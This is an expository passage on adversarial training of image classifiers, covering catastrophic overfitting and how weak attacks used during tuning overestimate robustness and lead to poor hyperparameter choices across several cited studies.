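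Wong and colleagues traced the failures to what they call catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes moderately robust, and then its accuracy under PGD falls to 0% within one or two epochs (passes through the training data). Catastrophic overfitting is faster than robust overfitting and, unlike it, also affects the training images.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records one such collapse around epoch 23 of 30. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under FGSM would have kept one from after the collapse.

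They also measured how the gradients changed. FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby, x + η, and averaged over images:

gradient alignment = E[ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Before the collapse the alignment was 0.95, and PGD raised the loss at most 5% more than FGSM did. One epoch later the alignment was 0.05, so the gradient at the original image barely predicted the loss a few units away.

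A very small network can do the same. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single layer of four filters, each responding to a small pattern in the image. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector, which greatly amplifies tiny changes between neighbouring pixels. When they set that filter to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the problem to particular filters in deep networks.

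The two groups disagree about why a random start helps. FGSM from the original image shifts almost every value by exactly +8 or −8, and Wong and colleagues suggested that the network learns to resist only such extreme changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every change to an extreme. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in the changes does not seem to matter. They argue that a random start helps by making the average change smaller, which keeps FGSM closer to the region where its gradient is valid. Shortening the step to 7/255 with no randomness gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, which is strong evidence for their explanation, at least at this budget.

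### More steps in training

Gradient masking is harder against attacks with several steps, but still possible. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with PGD-2 also collapsed, though only at larger perturbation budgets than FGSM training.

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) compares networks trained on ImageNet against longer attacks, with a budget of 16/255. Some were trained on attacked images alone and others on a mixture of attacked and unaltered images. Some of the mixed runs also used logit pairing, a penalty for giving different raw scores to the two versions of an image. The table shows accuracy under PGD-2000.

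| Steps in the training attack | Attacked images only | Mixture | Mixture with logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | about 0% | about 0% |

Reducing the training attack from 30 steps to five lowered robustness by only 3.3 points when the network trained on attacked images alone, but removed practically all of it when the network trained on either type of mixture. A developer therefore cannot tell from the number of attack steps used in training whether a model will withstand a long attack, because the result depends heavily on the rest of the training method.

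A short test would have hidden the problem. With logit pairing, the networks trained with 10 and 30 steps had similar accuracy under PGD-10, at 47.3% and 48.8%, but only 3.3% and 23.0% under PGD-2000. Another logit-pairing network had the highest PGD-10 accuracy of the eight that Xie and Yuille compared, at 50.2%, but only 0.8% under PGD-2000. The rounding step blocks the search completely, whereas the gradients in these networks still led to adversarial examples that ten steps were too few to reach.

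Xie and Yuille blame batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Attacked and unaltered images have different means and variances, and a mixed batch combines them. When they normalised the two kinds of image separately, mixed training gave 38.3% with 30 steps and 31.2% with five. They did not see the problem at a budget of 8/255, and earlier work had found that mixed training could produce robust models on smaller collections such as CIFAR-10. The figures near 0% may therefore be specific to large images and large budgets.

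### Preventing the collapse

The simplest remedy for catastrophic overfitting is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran PGD-5 on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped when accuracy against the attack suddenly dropped. The resulting network had 38.86% robust accuracy, compared with 0% if the run had continued to the end. But because it had not finished training, its accuracy on unaltered images was 14 percentage points lower than at the end of the full run.

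In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, a random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. But it makes FGSM training about three times slower, which loses much of the time saved by using a single-step attack.

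Researchers have since proposed many remedies that need less computation. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, including adding randomness, adding penalties to the training loss, and adapting step sizes during training. The *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast training methods, also describes one that removes label information during training. This remedy fits the explanation in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), which likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. On this view, the network overfits to the pattern the attack adds, much as it does in label leaking.

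The matter was still unsettled in late 2026. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, writes that the failure has returned in a new form after each new fix. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

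Pan then moved in small steps from a running average of the recent weights to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness, so minimising the training loss would do almost nothing to reverse the change. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, with 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10.

Pan's remedy is to measure PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after every epoch and to reset the network to its averaged weights if accuracy drops too far. Half of the training method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none ended in collapse with it, and accuracy under AutoAttack was then 50.45%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights also drift eventually. Pan therefore combined the reset with penalties that keep the network's scores for attacked and unaltered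 images close together.

The remedy also depends on which attack is used for the check. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD-3 rose to as much as 86%, so a developer who checked with PGD-3 would have seen an improvement and had no reason to reset the weights. Pan's PGD-3 took three steps of 2/255, so it could move each value at most 6/255 from its starting point, less than the budget of 8/255.

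## How often do settings chosen with a weak attack remain the best?

After catastrophic overfitting, a weak attack can make a network with no robustness look best. Most tuning decisions carry less risk, because a developer is usually looking for the most robust of several versions of a method that works, such as five learning rates. The tuning attack will overestimate the robustness of all five, but the developer will still pick the right one if it scores highest. Several groups have scored the same models under a weak and a stronger attack, so we can check how often this happens.

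### Counting pairs

A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that says how far two attacks put the same models in the same order. One common version, Kendall's tau, compares the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same model has the higher score under both attacks, and discordant if each model wins once. Then

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A tied pair counts as neither. Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

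The selection loss is the robustness that a developer gives up by trusting the tuning attack:

selection loss = final-attack robust accuracy of the best setting − final-attack robust accuracy of the setting that scored highest under the tuning attack

Tau weights every pair of models equally, however small the difference between them, while the selection loss depends only on how far apart two particular settings are.

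*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* by Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) provides data for both measures. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, varied one training setting at a time, and tested each model under PGD-10 with five restarts and under AutoAttack. One setting was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Using ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, they compared four variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with two optimisers from another family, Adam and AdamW.

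| Optimiser | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Overestimation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 53.78% | 48.22% | 5.56 |
| SGD-GC | 53.62% | 48.33% | 5.29 |
| SGD with ordinary momentum | 53.58% | 48.51% | 5.07 |
| SGD-GCC | 53.40% | 48.51% | 4.89 |
| Adam | 48.87% | 44.04% | 4.83 |
| AdamW | 46.58% | 42.39% | 4.19 |

Six optimisers make 15 pairs. Eight of these compare an SGD variant with Adam or AdamW, and the SGD variant scores more than four points higher in all eight under both attacks. Adam also beats AdamW under both, which makes nine concordant pairs. But among the four SGD variants, the order under AutoAttack reverses the order under PGD-10, with five discordant pairs and one tie. Tau is (9 − 5) / 15, or about 0.27.

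A developer who tuned with PGD-10 would choose Nesterov momentum, which has 48.22% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best available option has 48.51%, so tuning with PGD-10 loses only 0.29 percentage points.

Tau is low because nearly half of the pairs have very similar scores. The four SGD variants lie within 0.4 points of one another under either attack, and Gowal's group saw differences of about that size between repeat runs of a single setting. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, four settings would produce a reversal this complete about one time in 12. A developer can't identify the best SGD variant from PGD-10 scores, or from a single AutoAttack score for each variant.

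A higher tau can occur alongside a much larger selection loss. Brooks and colleagues scored four training methods under AutoPGD and AutoAttack. Tau is 0.5, because four of the six pairs of methods are concordant and only one is discordant. But the discordant pair is the best method under AutoPGD and the best method under AutoAttack, so the selection loss is 33 points.

### When the gaps are similar

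The selection loss depends on how much the overestimation gap varies between settings. Let W be a setting's score under the weak tuning attack, F its score under the final attack, and G = W − F its gap. If a is the setting that the developer chooses and b is the best one, then

F_b − F_a = (G_a − G_b) − (W_a − W_b)

For the optimisers, a is Nesterov momentum and b is ordinary momentum, so the loss is (5.56 − 5.07) − (53.78 − 53.58) = 0.49 − 0.20 = 0.29 points. Because a has the highest score under the tuning attack, the second bracket can't be negative, and the selection loss can't exceed the difference between the two gaps. PGD-10 overestimated every optimiser's robustness by at least four points, but the gaps differed by at most 1.37 points, so the selection loss couldn't be larger than that.

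The other comparisons by Pang and colleagues give similar results. Label smoothing trains the network with labels that give some probability to the wrong classes. Warm-up starts with a small learning rate or perturbation budget and raises it over the first 10 to 20 epochs. WRN-34-10 is a larger network than ResNet-18.

| What varied | Settings | Tau | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, ResNet-18 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
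| Label smoothing, ResNet-18 | 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, WRN-34-10 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Warm-up, ResNet-18 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Network design | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |

Tau ranges from 0.20 to 1, but the selection loss stays below 0.3 points. Pang and colleagues also compared two ways of running batch normalisation during the training attack. For five of six network designs, the same way scored higher under both attacks. For the sixth, choosing by PGD-10 lost 0.23 points.

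These losses may be slightly lower than the total loss from tuning with PGD-10, because Pang and colleagues also used PGD-10 to choose a checkpoint in every run and ran AutoAttack only on that checkpoint.

One setting in the paper is an exception. It stops the training attack soon after the attack fools the network on an image, so the network trains on milder adversarial examples. The version called 40/100 allows the attack one extra step from epoch 40 and another from epoch 100. Its robust accuracy was 0.36 points lower than that of ordinary adversarial training under PGD-10, but 2.47 points lower under AutoAttack.

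PGD-10 still ranks ordinary adversarial training first, so the selection loss is zero if only robustness matters. But training with the eased attack also raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.52% to 86.56%. A developer who relied on PGD-10 would see accuracy rise by four points and robustness fall by about a third of a point, and might well accept that trade. The real loss of robustness is nearly seven times as large. When developers weigh robustness against something else, the weak attack has to measure the size of a difference correctly as well as its direction.

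### Weakening the attack in training

Repeated checks with PGD-40 take only a small fraction of the computation that training does, so a developer with hundreds of settings to try would save more computation by weakening the attack inside training. The developer could train trial models with the weak attack, find good settings, and then use those settings with the strong attack. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tested whether the same settings are good with both attacks.

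They trained three kinds of network, each on a different image dataset, in two phases, first on unaltered images and then with adversarial training. They varied up to nine hyperparameters, including the learning rate, momentum and batch size in each phase and the share of adversarial examples in each batch. They also varied the perturbation budget, the number of epochs from 1 to 16, and the number of steps in the training attack from one (FGSM) to 20. The resulting 19,208 configurations took about 50,000 hours of GPU time.

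Tuning the two phases separately increased the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560, but with the first phase's settings fixed, allowing different settings in the second reduced the error on adversarial examples by up to 43%. The best results tended to come from lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Trials that take little compute are most useful when there are this many combinations to search.

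Mendes and colleagues then compared the errors of models trained with PGD-20 to those of models trained under the same settings with attacks that take less computation. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Network and images | Budgets | Correlation of PGD-5 and PGD-10 with PGD-20 | Correlation of FGSM with PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2/255, 4/255 | above 95% | above 95% |
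| ResNet-18, SVHN | 4/255, 8/255 | above 80%, usually above 90% | about 70% at 4/255, as low as 53% at 8/255 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 12/255 | above 80%, usually above 90% | above 90% |

PGD-5 was a good substitute for PGD-20 in most cases, and it cut the median training time on ImageNet by 42%. FGSM cut it by 54% but was much less reliable on SVHN. Mendes and colleagues attribute this to the known weaknesses of FGSM training at larger budgets, including catastrophic overfitting.

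To measure the practical benefit, they added the number of attack steps to an automatic tuning method called taKG. The method chooses which setting to try next and how much computation to use on the trial, and learns how well trials that use little computation predict the results of those that use more. On SVHN it found equally good settings 2.1 times faster than when it could vary only the number of epochs. On ImageNet it was 1.28 times faster, and on CIFAR-10 the search took 22 hours instead of 32.

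The largest speed-up came on SVHN, where the correlations were lowest. A trial that uses little compute can be useful without being very accurate, because it only has to guide the search towards settings worth testing in one that uses more. Mendes and colleagues judged every recommended setting by its results with the full 20-step training attack. Reducing the number of attack steps worked best when combined with reducing the number of epochs, and was less effective on its own than reducing the epochs alone.

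The study varied the attack used in training, so it does not show that a weak attack is good enough for measuring robustness. The paper never names the attack used to measure "adversarial error", but it describes only FGSM and PGD, so the attack was presumably one of these and not AutoAttack. If some settings produced models whose robustness PGD overestimates, those settings could look good both with the training attack that needs little compute and with the one that needs more, and the correlation would still be high.

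### The same architectures, trained in two ways

The largest direct comparison of attacks covers networks without adversarial training. It uses NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small network architectures that differ in which of five operations fills each of six positions. Of the 15,625 combinations, 6,466 are distinct. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked a network of each distinct architecture with FGSM, PGD, AutoPGD (100 steps) and Square (5,000 steps). The networks had been trained for 200 epochs on unaltered images.

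Kendall's tau was calculated between the architecture rankings for every pair of attacks and budgets. The rankings were more alike for one attack at different budgets than for different attacks, so an architecture that withstands FGSM well does not necessarily withstand AutoPGD well.

Jung and colleagues also simulated a developer who searches for a good architecture without testing every one. The table shows results for local search, which repeatedly moves to a better neighbouring architecture. The figures are averages over 100 searches, with an attack budget of only 1/255.

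| Architecture | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by accuracy on unaltered images | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% |
| Chosen by accuracy under FGSM | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% |
| Best in the catalogue for each attack | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 73.61% |

The search came within 0.14 points of the best possible result under FGSM. The selection loss was larger under the other attacks, at 4.1 points for Square, 10.6 for PGD and 30.8 for AutoPGD. Tuning with FGSM still added 4.4 points under AutoPGD compared with using no attack, but it missed most of the available improvement. The last row may exaggerate what a developer could have gained, because it shows the best architecture for each attack separately. The architecture that scored 54.02% under AutoPGD might classify unaltered images less accurately.

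Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, made the same comparison for adversarially trained networks. They trained the same 6,466 architectures against PGD-7 on three image collections, three times each, which took 107,000 hours of GPU time. They then compared how the architectures ranked under FGSM and PGD-20 at a budget of 8/255, using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' positions in the two lists instead of counting pairs. The correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.998, compared with 0.487 for Jung's networks, which had the same architectures and were attacked at the same budget.

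The choice of attack made no visible difference to the search. Local search found architectures with an average of 48.1% robust accuracy under PGD-20, whether it used FGSM or PGD-20. The architecture with the best average robustness in the catalogue had 48.2%.

Both studies used the same architectures, so this comparison is the clearest evidence that the training method determines how far a developer can trust a weak attack. Part of the contrast in the correlations may arise because networks without adversarial training usually have almost no accuracy under PGD at 8/255, which leaves few real differences to rank. But this can't explain the losses in Jung's search, where the budget was 1/255 and the scores were well above zero.

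The correlation of 0.998 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the catalogue includes some very poor architectures that come last under any test. Even accuracy on unaltered images had a correlation of 0.985 with accuracy under PGD-20, and a local search that used no attack still found architectures with 47.8% accuracy under PGD-20. The comparison also stops at PGD-20, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues did check five of the architectures for gradient masking by comparing PGD with Square. Square was slightly more effective only on the architecture with the fewest connections, where it reduced accuracy to 44.3%, compared with 45.3% for PGD.

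Their data show that developers who choose an architecture before adversarial training to save time could be misled by testing it with PGD. For networks trained on unaltered images, accuracy under PGD had a correlation of only 0.382 with the same architecture's accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images had a correlation of 0.970 with that later accuracy, so it would have given a much better forecast.

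Some developers try to save even more time by predicting robustness from quick measurements on an untrained network, such as its number of weights or the size of its gradients. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, checked 15 such measurements against Jung's data. The correlations weakened as the attack got stronger, from FGSM to PGD to AutoPGD. A statistical model combining all 15 measurements explained 88% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM and 66% under AutoPGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 65% under FGSM and 87% under AutoPGD, so a stronger attack does not always make robustness harder to predict.

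### Attacks of different types

So far, the final attack has mostly been a stronger version of the tuning attack. Attacks can also differ in what the attacker knows, and then the best settings for one may be among the worst for the other. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) compared two black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial training. In the transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on ten other networks and never sees the target's outputs. In the query attack, the attacker runs Square against the target itself, with up to 500 queries per image. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

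| Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.08 | 95% | 0% | 29% |

A developer who tuned the learning rate with the query attack would choose 0.08 and have no robustness to the transfer attack, which is a selection loss of 49 points. One who tuned it with the transfer attack would choose 0.0002 and have a selection loss of 14 points under the query attack. Running either attack for longer during tuning would not remove this conflict.

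Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to how smoothly the loss changes around an image. Low learning rates tend to produce networks with a less smooth loss, a link their measurements support. The gradients of these networks differ more from those of the attacker's ten networks, so adversarial examples made on the attacker's networks are less likely to work. But a less smooth loss also means that smaller changes can fool the network, which helps an attacker who can query it.

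None of these networks is robust in the sense most CIFAR-10 papers use. The attackers had no access to the weights and only 500 queries, a tenth of the number Jung and colleagues allowed Square. A white-box attack would probably break almost every image at any of the four learning rates. The results matter to a developer whose threat model is limited to black-box attackers.

Such a developer can avoid most of the conflict by tuning against both attacks. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size for high accuracy on unaltered images and a high score under whichever attack did more damage. The best combination for a single network had 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Both figures were slightly better than the best results from changing the learning rate alone, but accuracy on unaltered images was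 87%, compared with 95% at a learning rate of 0.08.

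## When does the weak attack choose the wrong settings?

A tuning attack leads to bad choices when the amount by which it overestimates robustness varies between settings about as much as robustness itself does. The choices are worse when it overestimates the least robust settings the most. Researchers have seen both problems in ordinary adversarial training, after changes as small as a different loss function or random seed.

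### Picking the best of twenty

As before, a setting's score W under the tuning attack is the sum of its score F under the final attack and its gap G, so a high W can come from a high F or a large G. F stands in here for true robustness. Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the part of the model's error that the attack misses, and they suspect that many defences score well mainly because of obscurity.

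We can calculate how much each part contributes. Suppose a developer compares 20 settings whose F and G vary independently, each following a normal distribution (the bell curve), with standard deviations σ_F and σ_G. The standard deviation of W is then √(σ_F² + σ_G²), and the highest of 20 normal values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's lead over the average setting divides between F and G in proportion to their variances:

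winner's lead in F = 1.87 × σ_F² / √(σ_F² + σ_G²)

winner's lead in G = 1.87 × σ_G² / √(σ_F² + σ_G²)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the same rule to language models trained to score well with an imperfect automatic judge. Part of the training effort goes into exploiting the judge's random errors.

The table gives the results when robustness has a standard deviation of one point.

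| Standard deviation of the gap | Winner's lead in robustness | Winner's lead in the gap | Selection loss | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.79 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 3.34 | 1.03 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the winner appears to be 4.2 points better than the average setting, but only 0.8 points of that lead are real. The other 3.3 will disappear under the final attack. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect this kind of disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. In this model, the winner is still always more robust than the average setting, so tuning with even a very poor attack is better than choosing at random.

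Neither formula includes the average gap. For the six optimisers that Pang and colleagues compared, the average gap was 5.0 points, but its standard deviation was 0.5, compared with 2.7 for robustness. Choosing by PGD-10 therefore lost only 0.29 points. For the six training losses that Gowal's group compared, the average gap was smaller, at 3.0 points, but its standard deviation was 1.6, almost as large as the 1.7 for robustness.

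### Training and tuning with the same loss

Most researchers use the same loss for the training attack and for adjusting the weights. The two losses can differ, and Gowal and colleagues tried several combinations.

For adjusting the weights, they used either plain adversarial training, which lowers the cross-entropy loss on attacked images, or TRADES, which lowers

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x + δ), f(x))

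KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second, weighted by β, rewards predictions that stay the same under attack.

Gowal and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, the KL divergence or the margin loss for the training attack. The margin loss is the highest raw score of any wrong class minus the raw score of the correct class, so an attack has succeeded when it is above zero. Many attackers prefer this loss because it often makes the search more effective. Gowal and colleagues therefore also used it in the PGD-40 attack that they compared with their final sequence.

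| Training method | Loss in the training attack | PGD-40 with margin loss | Final attacks | Overestimation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 |
| Plain | Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| TRADES | KL | 53.85% | 51.91% | 1.94 |
| Plain | KL | 50.67% | 48.53% | 2.14 |

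A developer who tuned with this PGD-40 attack would choose plain training with the margin loss. That model ranks second from last under the final attacks, and the selection loss is 3.97 points. Tau is only 0.07, because eight pairs are concordant and seven are discordant. Without the two models trained with the margin loss, tau rises to 0.67 and the selection loss falls to zero.

Gowal and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra training images. Plain training with the margin loss again came first under PGD-40, with 61.53%, and last under the final attacks, with 55.18%. The selection loss was 4.27 points and tau was −0.33, so the two rankings disagreed on more pairs of models than they agreed on. Without the two margin-trained models, the selection loss was 1.04 points and tau was zero, so the margin loss caused most of the selection loss but not all of it.

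It matters whether the training attack and PGD-40 share a loss, because a network can lower its training loss by distorting the loss surface around each image instead of becoming robust, as can happen in single-step training. If the training attack used the margin loss, PGD-40 with that loss follows the same gradient for more steps, so it is likely to miss the same harmful changes. An attack with a different loss starts in a different direction. The final sequence of attacks included two other losses. MultiTargeted also used a margin loss, but it aimed at a different wrong class in each restart.

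With each training method, the gap was largest when the training attack used the margin loss, which fits this explanation. But the table includes only one tuning attack, so it can't show whether margin training makes adversarial examples harder to find for margin-loss attacks in particular or for weak attacks in general. Testing the same six models under PGD-40 with the cross-entropy loss would help separate the two possibilities.

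Chance also affected the ranking. A selection loss of 3.97 points is far larger than the ±0.23 points by which the group's repeat runs varied, so the margin-trained model is less robust. Its lead under PGD-40 is much less certain, because five of the six models scored within 0.87 points of one another. If the experiment were repeated, TRADES with the margin loss might come first, giving a selection loss of 1.48 points, or TRADES with cross-entropy might, giving a selection loss of zero. PGD-40 could rule out the worst model in the table but could hardly separate the other five, whose scores under the final attacks ranged over four points.

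Gowal and colleagues found a larger gap with MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats images the model gets wrong differently from those it gets right. One large MART network, trained with extra images, had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the final attacks. Their best TRADES network of the same size had 67.16% under PGD-40 and 65.87% under the final attacks. A developer who relied on the weaker attacks would choose MART and lose 5.24 points of accuracy under the final attacks. The comparison is rough, since the two weak attacks differ and the TRADES network included other improvements. On a smaller network trained without extra images, MART and TRADES were almost equally robust, at 51.93% and 51.91%, so a developer could not have learned from small trials that MART would fall behind.

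### Gradients that work against each other

Gowal and colleagues don't explain why margin training masks gradients, but *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes one way it could happen. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two gradients, one that raises the score of the strongest wrong class and one that lowers the score of the correct class. If the two point in opposite directions, the larger one determines the attack's direction, and it may be the less useful one.

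Their example has a single input value, x. It starts at 0, and the attacker may change it by up to 2. The scores below are invented.

| x | −2 | 0 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong class | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin loss | +1 | −4 | −3 |

An adversarial example exists at −2. But suppose that, near 0, a small increase in x lowers both classes' scores, and the correct class's score falls twice as fast. The margin loss then rises to the right, so PGD moves to +2, where the classifier is still correct. An attack that only tried to raise the wrong class's score would move left and succeed.

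Ma and colleagues found this in practice on four published defences. On each, PGD broke more images when it only raised the strongest wrong class's score than when it used the complete margin loss. On a network with standard adversarial training, the complete loss worked better, as expected.

They name label smoothing as a major cause, because spreading probability evenly over the wrong classes makes the gradients of those classes' scores small, so the gradient of the correct class's score dominates. They adversarially trained the same CIFAR-10 network with and without heavy smoothing. Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%, under their own attack, which first optimises the two parts of the margin loss separately.

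The selection loss from choosing smoothing is only 0.16 points, well within chance variation. The larger risk is to the developer's other decisions. Smoothing appears to add 5.8 points, so a developer who can adopt only one change would choose it over one that really adds four points.

Ma and colleagues suggest that training methods that push away the nearest wrong class have a similar effect, because they leave all the wrong classes about equally far away. The same may have happened in Gowal's margin-trained networks, whose training attack always raised the strongest wrong class, but neither group tested this.

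Such gaps can matter a lot when researchers compare defences from different groups. In the same paper, Ma and colleagues tested 17 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 100 steps and five restarts for PGD. Adversarial interpolation, a training method that also uses label smoothing, had the highest accuracy under PGD, 73.05%, but only 36.46% under AutoAttack. The defence with the highest AutoAttack accuracy had 62.54% under AutoAttack and 64.98% under PGD, so choosing by PGD would lose about 26 points of AutoAttack accuracy.

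Tau is 0.28 across the 17 defences. Ma and colleagues identified six of them as having imbalanced gradients, and for the other 11, tau is 0.82 and the selection loss is zero. Removing the six was bound to raise tau, because Ma and colleagues picked them by how far their scores fell under a stronger attack. Still, PGD ranked most of these defences well, and a few exceptions were enough to lead to a poor choice. PGD also used far more steps here than most tuning attacks do, so extra steps alone would not have solved the problem.

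### The same settings with different seeds

TRADES did well in Gowal's comparison, and many researchers use it as a baseline for new methods. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that TRADES produces a model with masked gradients in some runs but not in others, even with identical settings. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. The two runs below differ only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the images.

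| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD-10 | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| AutoPGD with cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| AutoPGD with a loss based on raw scores | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack (all four combined) | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The run that Li and colleagues call unstable is more accurate than the other run on unaltered images and under PGD-10, but only half as accurate under AutoAttack. A developer who tuned with PGD-10 would choose it and lose almost 10 points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

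Square uses no gradients and did by far the most damage, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. But a developer could have chosen the right run without Square, because the regular run scores higher under each of AutoAttack's four parts. AutoPGD with cross-entropy would have been enough to choose between these two runs, although it misled Brooks and colleagues by more than 30 points in their comparison of training methods.

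Li and colleagues then trained ten models at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under Square. The table shows how many of the ten runs at each setting were unstable.

| β | Batch 128, learning rate 0.01 | Batch 128, learning rate 0.05 | Batch 128, learning rate 0.1 | Batch 256, learning rate 0.1 | Batch 512, learning rate 0.1 |
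|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Small values of β, small batches and high learning rates all made instability more common, and these are among the first settings a developer would tune. With β = 3, for example, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to none, so a developer searching over batch sizes would be comparing masked models with unmasked ones.

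Ten runs are too few to show that a setting is safe. If a quarter of all runs with some setting were unstable, ten runs would still all be regular about one time in 18. Chance could also explain the difference between one unstable run and none.

The number of classes seems to matter too. On CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 256, Li and colleagues found one unstable run in six with β = 1 and none with β = 3. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all three runs with β = 3 were unstable. But Tiny ImageNet also has larger images, and there were only three runs. All these experiments used one small network design on small images, so it is unclear how often the problem would occur with large networks and full-size photographs.

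### Why TRADES is sometimes unstable

In TRADES, the training attack searches for the change to the input that alters the network's prediction most, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to keep the prediction the same. Neither step uses the correct label. Li and colleagues argue that the network can overfit to this attack by reaching a state in which gradients no longer lead to large changes in the prediction, even though such changes are still possible.

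Their measurements during training fit this account. When a run became unstable, the network's accuracy on attacked training images suddenly came much closer to its accuracy on unaltered ones, and in some epochs exceeded it. A similar reversal occurs in label leaking, but this attack did not use the label. In one run that became unstable at epoch 102, the weight gradient of the KL term rose sharply in several batches, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed steady.

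The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who replaced the training attack in TRADES with ordinary PGD-10, which uses the correct label, and changed nothing else. The overestimation disappeared, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by about three points.

This result also limits the earlier point about shared losses. The original version of TRADES used different losses for the training and tuning attacks and often had a very large gap, while the modified version used the same kind of attack for both and had a normal gap. A developer therefore cannot rule out masking just by tuning with a different loss from the one used in training.

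Some unstable runs recovered on their own. In one, accuracy on unaltered training images dipped at epoch 142, and the signs of masking vanished in the same epoch. Li and colleagues suspect that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the region where its gradients were misleading.

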